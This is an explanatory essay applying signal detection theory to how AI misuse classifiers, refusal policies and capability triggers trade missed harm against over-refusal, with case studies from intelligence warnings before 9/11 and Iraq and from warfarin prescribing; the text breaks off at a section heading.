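# How public failures move AI safety thresholds between over-refusal and under-detection

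## How a threshold trades missed harm against false alarms

AI companies screen what people ask of their models, and they test the models themselves for dangerous abilities. In both cases the evidence is usually ambiguous. A question about how a toxin acts on nerve cells may come from a pharmacology student or from someone planning a poisoning, and both may type the same words. So a company has to set a threshold, which is how suspicious something must look before the company blocks, reports or restricts it. Tightening the threshold means flagging more cases. A harmful case that isn't flagged is a miss, and too many misses is under-detection. A harmless case that is flagged is a false alarm, and too many false alarms is over-refusal.

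Newspapers report the worst misses, and users complain about false alarms. Publicity may therefore determine where companies set the threshold, with a notorious miss pushing a company to block too much and complaints about blocking then pushing it to miss too much harm. Deciding what counts as too much requires a standard for how far the threshold should have moved. Such a standard has existed for about seventy years, and it takes only a little mathematics to explain.

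This trade-off applies to three kinds of decision in AI safety. A misuse classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those that look harmful. A refusal policy is the set of rules, trained into a model or written in its instructions, on what the model declines to do. A dangerous-capability trigger is a level of measured or suspected ability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. All three require somebody to convert evidence "that is a matter of degree" into a yes or a no, a step that Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, described for diagnosis in general. They differ in scale and pace, since a classifier judges single requests, perhaps millions of them, while a capability trigger concerns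 one model, and people may argue over it for weeks.

### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft by radar, and psychology and medicine later adopted it. It can be applied to a classifier that gives every request a suspicion score. Harmless requests mostly score low, though a novelist's question about a murder will score higher than a question about pasta. A graph of how often each score occurs among harmless requests has a roughly bell-shaped hump, and harmful requests form another hump further to the right. The humps overlap in the middle, where a request with a given score could be harmless or harmful.

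*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses the example of eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In its hypothetical figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, says that when an algorithm scores airline passengers, the scores of dangerous and harmless people will also overlap, however accurate the algorithm is.

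A threshold is a vertical line through this picture, and the system flags every request to the right of it. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that are flagged, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless requests that are flagged. Because the same line cuts both humps, moving it left raises both rates and moving it right lowers them. No move can therefore reduce misses and false alarms together.

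Two numbers describe any detector of this kind:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.93) is about 1.5, and z(0.07) is about −1.5. The sensitivity d' ("d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two humps. The criterion c is the line's position relative to the midpoint between those peaks. At c = 0, the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. A lower c means more flagging.

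Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example of an observer who catches 47 of 60 signals and raises 21 false alarms in 60 empty trials. H is 0.78 and FA is 0.35, so d' is 1.17 and, by the formula above, c is −0.20. These values describe a middling detector that leans slightly towards flagging. Landy measures c from the peak of the harmless distribution and so gets 0.385 for the same threshold. In a small test, a detector can make no false alarms or catch every signal, and either result makes z infinite. The usual fix is to add half a case to the counts. Researchers have recently begun to measure refusals this way. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats unsafe requests as the signal and explicit refusals as the "yes", and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses "refusal threshold" to mean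 c.

Skill and threshold need separate numbers because a detector's behaviour can change a great deal while its skill stays the same. In an example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts on any mammogram suggesting at least a 5% chance of cancer catches 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2% raises those figures to 95 and 50. Swets and colleagues leave the reader to judge whether the radiologist's skill is the same in both cases, but d', which measures skill, barely changes, from 1.68 to 1.64, while c, which measures the threshold, drops from 0 to −0.82.

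The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against FA for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Changing the threshold moves the detector along this curve, while raising d' puts it on a different curve, nearer the top left corner, where a perfect detector would sit. The curve starts steep and flattens out, so as the detector flags more, each additional catch brings more false alarms.

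That jump can reduce both errors, and it does happen in practice. Swets and colleagues describe a study in which six general radiologists read mammograms in their usual way and then, months later, read them again with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the radiologists caught 67% of cancers unaided and 80% with the aids. The aids could instead be used to cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8% while still catching 67% of cancers. For 1,000 referred patients, of whom 32% have cancer, that means 42 more cancers found, 82 fewer false alarms, or some mixture of the two.

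A jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, lowers d'. It makes a harmful request look harmless, which moves part of the right-hand hump to the left. A company that responds by lowering its threshold is compensating for lost sensitivity. It may have no quicker remedy, but the model will also refuse more harmless requests.

### Where the line should go

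Take one request, with a score of x. Blocking it does damage if it is harmless, and letting it through does damage if it is harmful. On average, blocking is the better bet when

P(harmful | x) × cost of a miss > P(harmless | x) × cost of a false alarm

where the bar means "given". Nobody observes these probabilities directly. Bayes' rule, though, splits the odds of harm into two pieces that one can estimate. There are the odds before anybody looked at the request, and there is the likelihood ratio: how much more often a score of x turns up among harmful requests than among harmless ones. Substitute and rearrange, and the rule is to flag when

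likelihood ratio > [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Their version also counts the benefits of correct decisions. To keep the formula short, "cost of a false alarm" here means how much worse it is to block a harmless request than to let it through, and "cost of a miss" means how much worse it is to let a harmful request through than to block it.

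P(harmful) is the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. The cost ratio is the number of false alarms one is willing to accept to avoid one miss. In misuse screening, these two push the threshold strongly in opposite directions, and Landy finds the same conflict in airport baggage screening. Bombs are so rare that screeners have reason to demand strong evidence before flagging a suitcase, but missing one is so disastrous that they also have reason to flag on weak evidence. Landy adds that people choose thresholds poorly when the probabilities are this lopsided.

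If both humps are bell curves of the same width, the likelihood ratio at a distance x from the midpoint is e raised to the power d'x. Taking logarithms gives the best position of the line directly, in the form that Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, use:

c* = ln(the right-hand side of the rule) / d'

Because of the division by d', base rates and the relative severity of missed harm and false alarms should move the threshold less for a good detector than for a poor one. A good detector's scores carry more information, so they should determine the outcome in more cases.

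The rule can also be stated as a probability. If a miss is N times as bad as a false alarm, the system should block whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in (N + 1). Any threshold therefore implies a value of N, even if the person who set it never wrote one down. A radiologist who acts at a 5% chance of cancer is behaving as if one missed cancer were as bad as 19 false alarms. At 2%, the implied figure is 49.

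Assuming the two curves are equally wide simplifies the math. Landy shows that when one is wider than the other, they cross twice and a single threshold is no longer ideal. The likelihood-ratio rule still holds, but the simple formula for c* does not. Serious misuse is also rare enough that the answer can depend on the far tails of the curves, where data are scarcest. The numbers that follow illustrate the logic and do not estimate any real system.

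### A million requests

Suppose a company handles a million requests, 100 of them harmful, with a good classifier whose d' is 3. It would score a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 98% of the time. The company judges one miss to be as bad as 10,000 false alarms. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 9,999 to 1, which almost exactly offsets the greater weight on misses, so the best threshold is midway between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests. At that threshold, the classifier catches about 93 of the harmful requests and blocks about 67,000 harmless ones.

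| Setting | d' | False alarms accepted per miss avoided | Best c | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 10,000 | 0.00 | 93 | 67,000 |
| Misses weighted ten times more | 3 | 100,000 | −0.77 | 99 | 232,000 |
| Better classifier | 4 | 10,000 | 0.00 | 98 | 23,000 |

If the company decides that a miss is ten times worse than it had thought, the best line moves left. The classifier then catches about 99 harmful requests and blocks 232,000 harmless ones. That is five or six more catches and some 165,000 more blocks, or roughly 30,000 extra blocks per extra catch on average. Near the new line, each extra catch adds about 100,000 blocks, which is the most the company said it would accept. Moving the line cannot reduce both kinds of error, but improving the classifier to a d' of 4 with the original weight on a miss cuts misses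 from about seven to about two and blocked harmless requests by two thirds.

At the starting point, only about one flag in 700 is for a harmful request. This share, called the precision, is low mostly because the base rate of harmful requests is low. A chapter by the psychologist Gary McClelland in *Intelligence Analysis* (Fischhoff and Chauvin, 2011) gives a more familiar example. A company tests 1,000 employees for drugs, and 20 of them are users. The test catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which makes it better than the classifier above. It flags 19 users and 49 non-users, so a positive result is right 28% of the time. If only one person in 10,000 were a user, a positive result from the same test would be right about once in 530.

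So a user who discovers that almost every blocked request was harmless has learned very little about whether the threshold is wrong. In the example, the company knows those 67,000 requests are probably harmless and blocks them as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A journalist who finds a harmful request that got past the classifier has also learned very little, because about seven in every million do so even at the best available setting.

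How much harm an error does also depends on the action a flag triggers. Swets and colleagues point out that when several graded actions are available, one can set two or three thresholds on the same scale. A fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, makes each false alarm less harmful and so justifies flagging on weaker evidence. Reporting the user to the police makes a false alarm much more harmful, so the threshold for reporting should require stronger evidence.

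### What would count as overcorrection

Overcorrection is a larger threshold change than the new evidence, or a considered revision of the costs, would justify. Let c* be the best threshold given everything learned from an incident about base rates, sensitivity and costs. A company has overcorrected if its new threshold c is below c* after tightening or above c* after loosening. The size of the move alone doesn't show whether a company overcorrected, since a company whose threshold was badly placed should move it a long way.

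Whether tightening a threshold is an overcorrection depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the move from c = 0 to c = −0.77 raises the total harm from errors from the equivalent of about 134,000 false alarms to about 244,000, so it is an overcorrection. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the same move, with the same error rates, cuts the total from about 735,000 to about 349,000. A company could therefore defend any tightening by announcing that it now gives misses more weight. This is why the definition includes the word "considered". The company should have a reason for the new weight beyond the fact that a miss made the news. How it might set that weight beforehand is a separate problem.

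In mammography, the threshold may have changed for a good reason that anyone could inspect. After the radiologists' study, doctors gained a less invasive needle biopsy, which made false alarms less hard on patients. Swets and colleagues suggest that the threshold in practice may have become more lenient as a result.

An incident can also be evidence about the base rate. If the company learns that 200 requests in a million are harmful, rather than the 100 it had assumed, the best c falls from 0 to −0.23 and the number of harmless requests blocked rises from 67,000 to about 102,000. Even a doubling of the base rate therefore justifies less than a third of the move to −0.77. A single publicised miss is weak evidence of a doubling, because the company should already have been expecting seven misses.

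In laboratory experiments, people usually adjust their criterion too little. When one kind of event becomes more likely or better paid, they shift the criterion in the right direction but, as Landy reports, by less than is optimal in theory. Locke and Robinson reanalyse an experiment in which volunteers told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly naming the high one. The best criterion was −0.4. Volunteers without symptoms averaged −0.13, about a third of the way from neutral to the best criterion, and those with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05, slightly on the wrong side of neutral. These people faced a fixed payoff over many trials and their mistakes weren't made public, so the result may not carry over to companies. Still, the laboratory evidence gives no reason to presume that people overcorrect after a public failure, so overcorrection has to be demonstrated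 case by case.

In a chapter in Fischhoff and Chauvin, McClelland speculates the opposite, that a highly publicised mistake moves the threshold away from that mistake and towards the other one. One of McClelland's examples is from the Persian Gulf, where an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS Stark in May 1987, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the plane without judging it hostile. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew took for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. McClelland thinks the attack on the Stark probably left commanders readier to err on the side of firing. That may be right, but two unrelated disasters could also happen to be a miss followed by a false alarm, and two events are too few to show which explanation is correct.

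A rise in false alarms alone might come from a moved threshold or from a worse detector. The hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (FA) from before and after the rise could distinguish the two, because one can use them to compute d' (sensitivity) and c (the threshold) for each period and see which changed. Comparing the new threshold with the optimal one, c*, also requires the base rate and the harm done by each kind of error, because c* depends on both.

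Companies can measure false alarms much more easily than misses. When harm is rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is close to the share of requests the system blocks. To find a single miss at the starting point of the example, a reviewer would have to read about 140,000 unflagged requests. Companies can instead test the detector on requests already known to be harmful, but a warning from Swets and colleagues about medical studies applies here too. Firmly confirmed cases tend to be the easy ones, so a detector tested on them will look better than it is.

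Developers cannot compute d' or c for dangerous-capability triggers because they lack the rates needed to do so. A developer assesses only a handful of models, and for most of them nobody will ever learn whether a restriction prevented anything. The rule for the best threshold still applies, but the only way to check a decision against it is to ask what evidence the developer had and what consequences it faced from missed harms and false alarms, and whether either had changed as much as the threshold did.

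## Intelligence warning after September 11 and the Iraq weapons estimate

Like AI developers setting a dangerous-capability trigger, intelligence agencies have long had to decide whether ambiguous signs of a rare disaster justify a warning. The public mostly hears about the decisions that went wrong. The intelligence failures before September 11 and in the Iraq weapons estimate thirteen months later are the standard example of a warning threshold that may have swung from too high to too low.

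US intelligence agencies failed to predict the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. In October 2002 the agencies judged in a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded the following March, and their searchers found no active programmes. Critics had already accused the agencies of failing to "connect the dots" before September 11, and now accused them of inferring too much from the evidence on Iraq.

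### Accountability ping-pong

The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, use this pair of failures to argue that blame pushes agencies back and forth between misses and false alarms without making them more accurate. In what they call the "beta-shift cycle", critics attack an agency for a miss, so it starts to warn on weaker evidence. The false alarms that follow give it a reputation for crying wolf, so it demands stronger evidence, which makes another miss more likely. Beta is another measure of the threshold, the likelihood ratio at that point, so an agency that lowers its beta also lowers its c.

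Tetlock and Mellers use the example of two forecasters who are equally good at telling unstable authoritarian regimes from stable ones. One, after harsh criticism for false alarms, accepts many misses to avoid a single false alarm, and the other does the reverse. Both are on the same ROC curve, and more blame can only move them along it. The main harm of ping-pong, they argue, is the missed chance to move both forecasters to a higher curve with better methods. An agency that expects punishment whatever it does will look for ways to escape criticism and will be reluctant to publish its track record.

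They trace the blame to familiar biases. People who know how things turned out exaggerate how foreseeable the outcome was, and they judge decisions more by results than by the quality of the reasoning. Partisans also demand less evidence for claims they like than for claims they dislike.

Blame does reverse. After September 11, reformers pressed the agencies to share more information, and critics faulted the CIA for staying off a shared network called SIPRNet. The CIA's reluctance looked wise in 2010, when an army private, Chelsea Manning, copied thousands of documents from that network and passed them to WikiLeaks. But this reversal in criticism doesn't establish that anybody's threshold moved, and the argument that one did is much weaker. Tetlock and Mellers describe the curves in their diagram of the costs of ping-pong as "purely speculative" and stress that nobody knows which curve the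 agencies are on.

The September 11 and Iraq pair is weak evidence for the cycle theory, for the same reason as the Stark and Vincennes pair. If misses and false alarms were equally common and came in random order, a false alarm would still follow half of all misses. One such pair therefore favours the theory by two to one at most, and by less if writers choose pairs of failures because they fit it.

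The theory also allows for responses other than a swing. An agency that expects blame for both errors can hedge its estimates so heavily that no outcome could prove them wrong, and Tetlock and Mellers think a rational agency would do this. Outsiders, and perhaps the agency's own managers, would then be unable to tell where its threshold was.

Blame for misses and false alarms may also be uneven. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) observe in a later commentary, *Judging political judgment*, that failing to predict a big event usually hurts a forecaster more than predicting one that never comes. An analyst whose only error was missing the outbreak of World War III could expect no praise. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) list the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence among the objections to scoring analysts on accuracy. According to this defence, underestimating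 an enemy is so much worse than overestimating one that inflated warnings are reasonable. If agencies do find misses much more painful than false alarms, repeated scandals should push them steadily towards over-warning, with only weak swings back.

### Why more warnings can mean less response

Scholars of surprise attack had worried about this trade-off for decades. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that reorganising agencies cannot prevent strategic failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent and reforms decay. Leaders often dismiss correct warnings, so intelligence failures are hard to separate from policy failures. The usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis and devil's advocates, either demand too much of leaders' time or are what Betts called "mixed blessings". After Iraq, a presidential commission recommended more centres where analysts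 from different agencies would pool their work. According to a CIA review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts replied that such centres reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information.

Worst-case analysis is the remedy that most directly affects thresholds. An agency that assumes the worst will be surprised less often but will raise more false alarms, and leaders who have heard many false alarms take the next one less seriously. In signal detection terms, analysts lower their threshold for warning while leaders raise theirs for acting, so the system as a whole may be no more likely to act than before.

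The usual example is Israel in 1973, where the false alarm came first, the reverse of the Iraq case. In the spring, Egypt appeared to be preparing to cross the Suez Canal. Israel called up reservists at considerable expense, and no attack came. In the autumn, Egypt and Syria massed their forces again, and this time Israel waited until the morning of October 6 to mobilise fully, hours before they attacked.

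The spring alarm may not have caused the autumn miss. Israeli military intelligence had rated war unlikely in the spring as well, and the generals had mobilised anyway, so the analysts' threshold may not have moved at all. But their reassurance carried more weight after the spring, because events had seemed to prove them right. Prior beliefs could also explain the miss. The official Israeli inquiry blamed a fixed idea that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep into Israel. Jervis (2010) similarly argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* that Israel and the United States did not grasp that President Sadat wanted only enough of a fight to unsettle the status quo and draw the Americans in as brokers. Analysts who held these beliefs could have missed the attack even without an earlier false alarm.

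The spring alarm may have been correct, since Egypt could have held back because Israel mobilised. Tetlock and Mellers list such self-negating prophecies among the persistent obstacles to scoring analysts. A misuse classifier rarely has this problem, because blocking a request does not change what the request was for.

A shift in estimates can be hard to explain even for people with access to the files. In the early 1960s, the CIA judged that a violent upheaval in Iran was almost certain in the long run. From 1966 it described the Shah's position as solid, and it held this view until the revolution of 1978. In a 1979 memo that Jervis reprints, a CIA reviewer named Knorr asked whether the earlier pessimism had produced a "cry wolf" effect. Knorr thought it had not, because the early estimates had placed the upheaval too far in the future for anyone to be disappointed when it didn't happen.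 The other possible causes were a growing Iranian army, poorer information, a change in American policy and a change of analysts, and Knorr could not choose among them.

### What moved the Iraq estimate

The Iraq case is better documented, and Jervis, a political scientist, tested the common explanations against each other. If blame for September 11 lowered the agencies' threshold for warning, the alarming judgments about Iraq should date from after the attacks, but many are older. Detailed reports that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories began to arrive in 2000. The alarm over aluminium tubes, which a CIA analyst took for parts of centrifuges to enrich uranium, began in the spring of 2001. Jervis concludes that new reports from the field, which turned out to be wrong, explain much of the difference between the estimates of the Clinton years and those of 2002. The official commission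 on September 11 published its criticisms only in 2004, two years after the later estimates, though others had criticized the agencies from the start.

The agencies held throughout that there was no credible evidence of an Iraqi role in September 11 or of a working partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda, even though scattered reports of such links existed and senior officials repeatedly demanded that analysts look again. Jervis uses this episode as evidence that the agencies could resist political pressure. It is equally strong evidence against a general drop in the threshold after September 11, which should have shown most clearly on terrorism, where the agencies had just failed. Foreign services, including those of countries that opposed the war, also appear to have believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, though nobody had blamed them for September 11.

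The swing theory explains the Iraq estimate better if it starts from an earlier miss than September 11. After the Gulf War of 1991, the agencies discovered that they had greatly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes, partly because Iraq had hidden them well. Jervis writes that people who have been proved wrong about something important make sure not to repeat the mistake and are then likely to make the opposite one. He calls this overlearning, and thinks it left analysts unlikely to miss any real Iraqi activity but prone to read too much into what they saw. The agencies learned a second lesson in 1998, when a commission under Donald Rumsfeld faulted them for assuming that hostile states could not adapt imported goods to build missiles. Jervis gives this lesson as one of five reasons for the error over the tubes, which were in fact for artillery rockets.

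Some tightening after 1991 was justified, though. The agencies had learned that this government built such weapons and hid them well, which is evidence about the base rate and about how much they could expect to see. The best sign that they still overcorrected is how they handled Iraqi deception. Analysts assumed concealment, so they treated finding nothing as a sign of how well Iraq had hidden things, and no search result could have counted against their belief. One CIA memo cited years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors as an indication that the biological production units were "well hidden".

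September 11 probably changed the threshold of the policymakers who read the estimates more than that of the analysts who wrote them. President Bush argued that after the attacks, the risk of Saddam Hussein passing weapons to terrorists was no longer acceptable. Tetlock and Mellers cite the journalist Ron Suskind's account that Vice President Cheney considered even a 1% chance of missing an Iraqi weapons programme too high. Acting on a 1% chance implies that one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, and here a false alarm meant a war. The politicians had changed how they weighed misses against false alarms, which can lead a government to act on weaker evidence even if its analysts judge that evidence exactly as before. Jervis doubts that a more cautious estimate would have stopped Bush once he had moved towards war in the winter of 2001–2.

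Bad sources could have produced the false alarm even if the threshold had not changed. The agencies had relied on the UN inspectors for much of what they knew, and when the inspectors left in 1998 nothing adequate replaced them. British intelligence had five human sources, none of whom claimed first-hand knowledge of the weapons programmes. The most important source on biological weapons was an Iraqi known as Curveball, who made his story up. German intelligence controlled access to him, only one American met him, and American analysts worked from summaries of German summaries. The army's own specialists overlooked the Italian rocket that Iraq was copying and said the tubes were poor material for rockets.

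All of this lowers sensitivity, and lower sensitivity alone can produce many false alarms. If d' falls from 2 to 1 while c stays at 0, the false-alarm and miss rates both rise from 16% to 31%. Jervis also considers the role of luck. Without Curveball, and with a different CIA analyst on the tubes, the estimate would have been far less alarming.

The official inquiries rejected the simpler explanation that most outside observers preferred, that the agencies told the White House what it wanted to hear. As Jervis reports their findings, the Senate intelligence committee blamed "groupthink" and analysts' building one assessment on another without carrying the doubts forward. The presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction thought the worst failure was that analysts never considered that Iraq might have ended its programmes. In Britain, the Butler inquiry found it odd that nobody took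 much interest when UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and turned up nothing. These faults in how analysts handled evidence don't show whether the threshold for a warning was lower in 2002 than in 2000.

The inquiries also had trouble ruling out pressure. When Richard Kerr, who led one of the CIA's internal reviews, said that some people always feel pushed in such situations, a Senate interviewer answered that the committee couldn't find any of them. "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you," Kerr replied. Jervis suspected politics at first but came to largely agree with the official reports, mainly because so many of the mistaken beliefs predated the political interest in them. He makes an exception for the last months before the invasion, when analysts could see that war was coming whatever they wrote. He suspects that they then stopped examining the evidence carefully.

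Jervis thinks the analysts got it wrong because the wrong answer was by far the most plausible one. Iraq had built such weapons before, had used chemical weapons, had reasons to want more and was obstructing inspectors for no other apparent reason. In his view, even faultless analysts should have concluded from the evidence of the time that Iraq probably had active programmes. Their mistake was to sound too sure. Jervis writes that they had enough evidence to win a civil suit against Saddam but wrote as though they had enough for a criminal conviction. If he is right, the estimate was partly an overstatement and partly bad luck, and overlearning from 1991 made analysts both readier to believe Iraq had the programmes and more certain of it. September 11 played only a small part in the estimate itself.

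### What the scored forecasts show

Few agencies measure the accuracy of their forecasts, but some researchers have done it for them. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10. Two outside experts later established what had happened.

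The analysts did very well, putting 94% of their forecasts on the correct side of even odds. Given one randomly chosen event that happened and one that didn't, they would have rated the first more likely about 94% of the time. Assuming normal distributions with equal variance, that corresponds to a d' of about 2.2. Their main fault was underconfidence. When they gave an event a 75% chance, a forecast of 90% would have been more accurate. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to a professional norm of caution, which may come from having to answer to sceptical audiences. A follow-up paper, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), translated the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and found good calibration and underconfidence again.

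This underconfidence can't be taken as evidence that Iraq made analysts afraid to commit themselves, because the data begin two years after the invasion and there is nothing earlier to compare them with. Underconfidence is also different from a high threshold for warning. An underconfident forecaster rates likely events too low and unlikely ones too high. A government that acts only on near-certainty would then miss more threats, while one that acts on a 1% chance would get more false alarms. The Canadians' average probability was within one percentage point of the share of events that occurred, so overall they didn't tend to rate events as too likely or too unlikely. Even if they had, the tendency would have been hard to interpret, because an "event" in this study could be something not happening, such as a candidate failing to win office.

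Tetlock and Mellers replied that the questions may have been easy. Nearly all of the forecasts (96%) covered less than a year, and the analysts were almost perfectly right on more than half of them. The experts rated the questions' difficulty only after they knew the outcomes. A question about whether two navies will clash by a certain date looks easy once the date has passed without a clash, even though one nervous junior officer might have started one.

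A much larger study found the opposite. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending advanced military colleges. They made 63,130 estimates of the chance that a statement was true, most about current facts and some about the future. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. About two thirds of the participants would have scored better by answering "50%" to everything.

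They also erred more by accepting false statements than by doubting true ones. Statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 percentage points, while the gap for statements they rated at 90% was 33 points. To check whether the wording of the questions was responsible, Friedman wrote 280 of them in two opposite versions and gave each official one version at random. For example, some officials might estimate the chances that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others the chances of the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

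This is the best available measurement of a lean towards false positives among security officials, but "false positive" here means believing a false statement, and many of the statements had nothing to do with threats. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever is put to them. Neither explanation requires a previous failure. The same lean is another possible cause of the Iraq error. Analysts asked whether the tubes were for centrifuges may have leaned towards yes because the question was put that way, and Friedman thinks they would have done better to weigh centrifuges against rockets and other uses from the start.

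The Canadian and NATO results conflict less than they seem to. The Canadians were specialists writing about their own regions, and managers and colleagues reviewed their forecasts before anyone outside saw them. Friedman's officials gave quick answers to thirty or forty survey questions on many subjects. The survey measured people's initial intuitions, while the Canadian forecasts show what such intuitions became after one organisation's procedures. The intuitions are also easy to improve, since officials who spent two minutes reading about earlier groups' overconfidence gave more cautious and more accurate answers. But such a warning could also overcorrect. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, feared that agencies' blanket instructions to beware of overconfidence would mostly shift thresholds and produce underconfidence, because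 some analysts were already underconfident. They had no before-and-after figures to test this prediction.

The closest thing to such figures is Nicholas Miller's study, summarised by Friedman, of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American National Intelligence Estimates. The early judgments were badly overconfident, and later ones were better. This counts against the most pessimistic version of the ping-pong argument, because the agencies seem to have learned over the years, at least on this subject.

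None of these researchers compared an agency's hit rate and false-alarm rate before and after a notorious failure, and apparently nobody else has done so for intelligence warnings. The beta-shift cycle is therefore still a hypothesis. To test it, an agency would have to score its warnings on one kind of question for years before and after a failure. Even then, disasters are so rare that the sample might be too small. American agencies have traditionally resisted keeping such scores because, according to Friedman, the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

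## Doctors and child protection workers after known errors

Researchers lack counts of what intelligence agencies did before and after something went wrong, but they have them for hospitals and family courts, whose records cover thousands of similar decisions. Most of the medical studies deal with errors that only the doctor and a few colleagues knew about. The best-documented public scandal comes from English child protection.

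### Bleeds and strokes

Warfarin is a drug that reduces blood clotting. Doctors prescribe it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send a clot to the brain and cause a stroke. It prevents many strokes but sometimes causes serious bleeding, so a doctor has to decide how high a patient's risk of stroke must be to justify prescribing it.

In *Impact of Adverse Events on Prescribing Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson, Laupacis and colleagues (2006) used hospital and prescription records from Ontario to study what doctors did after a patient came to harm. They identified 530 doctors who had a patient bleed badly on warfarin and who treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in both the three months before the bleed and the three months after. They compared each doctor's last such patient before the bleed with the first one after it, so differences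 in how cautious doctors generally are can't explain the result. They did the same for 704 doctors who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin, and repeated both comparisons for later periods.

The table gives the odds that a patient received warfarin after the event, divided by the odds before it. A figure below 1 means doctors prescribed warfarin less often after the event, and the 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

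| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62–1.00) | 0.95 (0.75–1.19) |
| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46–0.79) | 1.05 (0.82–1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46–0.81) | 1.22 (0.96–1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54–0.97) | 1.23 (0.96–1.58) |

At its largest, the drop after a bleed was from about 48% of patients to about 36%, and prescribing was still lower a year later. As a check, Choudhry and colleagues counted prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug that doesn't act on clotting. Those didn't change significantly after either event, so the doctors had not become wary of prescribing drugs in general.

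It's hard to see this as learning. Clinical trials had already measured the benefits of warfarin, and any doctor who prescribes it should expect some bleeds, so one more is weak evidence about the next patient. A bleed doesn't show that the prescription was a mistake. The doctors also seem to have been prescribing too little already. About 92% of the patients were at high risk of stroke by the guidelines of the time, yet fewer than half got the drug. Some of the others must have had good reasons to avoid it that the records don't show, but there is no obvious reason such patients would become more common after a bleed. The doctors probably started with too high a threshold for treatment and then raised it further, which is closer to a demonstrated overcorrection than anything in the intelligence cases.

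The difference between doctors' reactions to bleeds and to strokes is less certain than the drop after bleeds. On this scale, a fall to 0.60 is as large as a rise to 1.67, and the stroke figures for the same months make such a rise very unlikely. But by the last quarter of the year the fall was only to 0.72, equivalent to a rise to 1.39, and the stroke figures are compatible with that. The study was large enough to detect a 30% increase in the odds but not a 15% one. Doctors clearly reacted more to bleeds in the first six months, but they may also have reacted to strokes, later and more weakly.

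To explain the difference, Choudhry and colleagues cite the "chagrin factor", the idea that doctors avoid the choices they would most regret. They suggest that doctors regret harm they caused by acting more than harm they failed to prevent. A doctor can also attribute a stroke to the disease, while a bleed on warfarin is easily traced to the prescription. The patient has little reason to care about this distinction, since a disabling stroke is just as bad when nobody's decision caused it. So a doctor who gives extra weight to harm caused by acting weighs strokes against bleeds differently from the patient.

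This asymmetry would also produce a different pattern from the swings that Tetlock and Mellers describe. If bleeds reduce prescribing and strokes don't raise it again, a run of ordinary bad luck will move the threshold steadily in one direction, at least until the memory of each bleed fades.

### The next delivery

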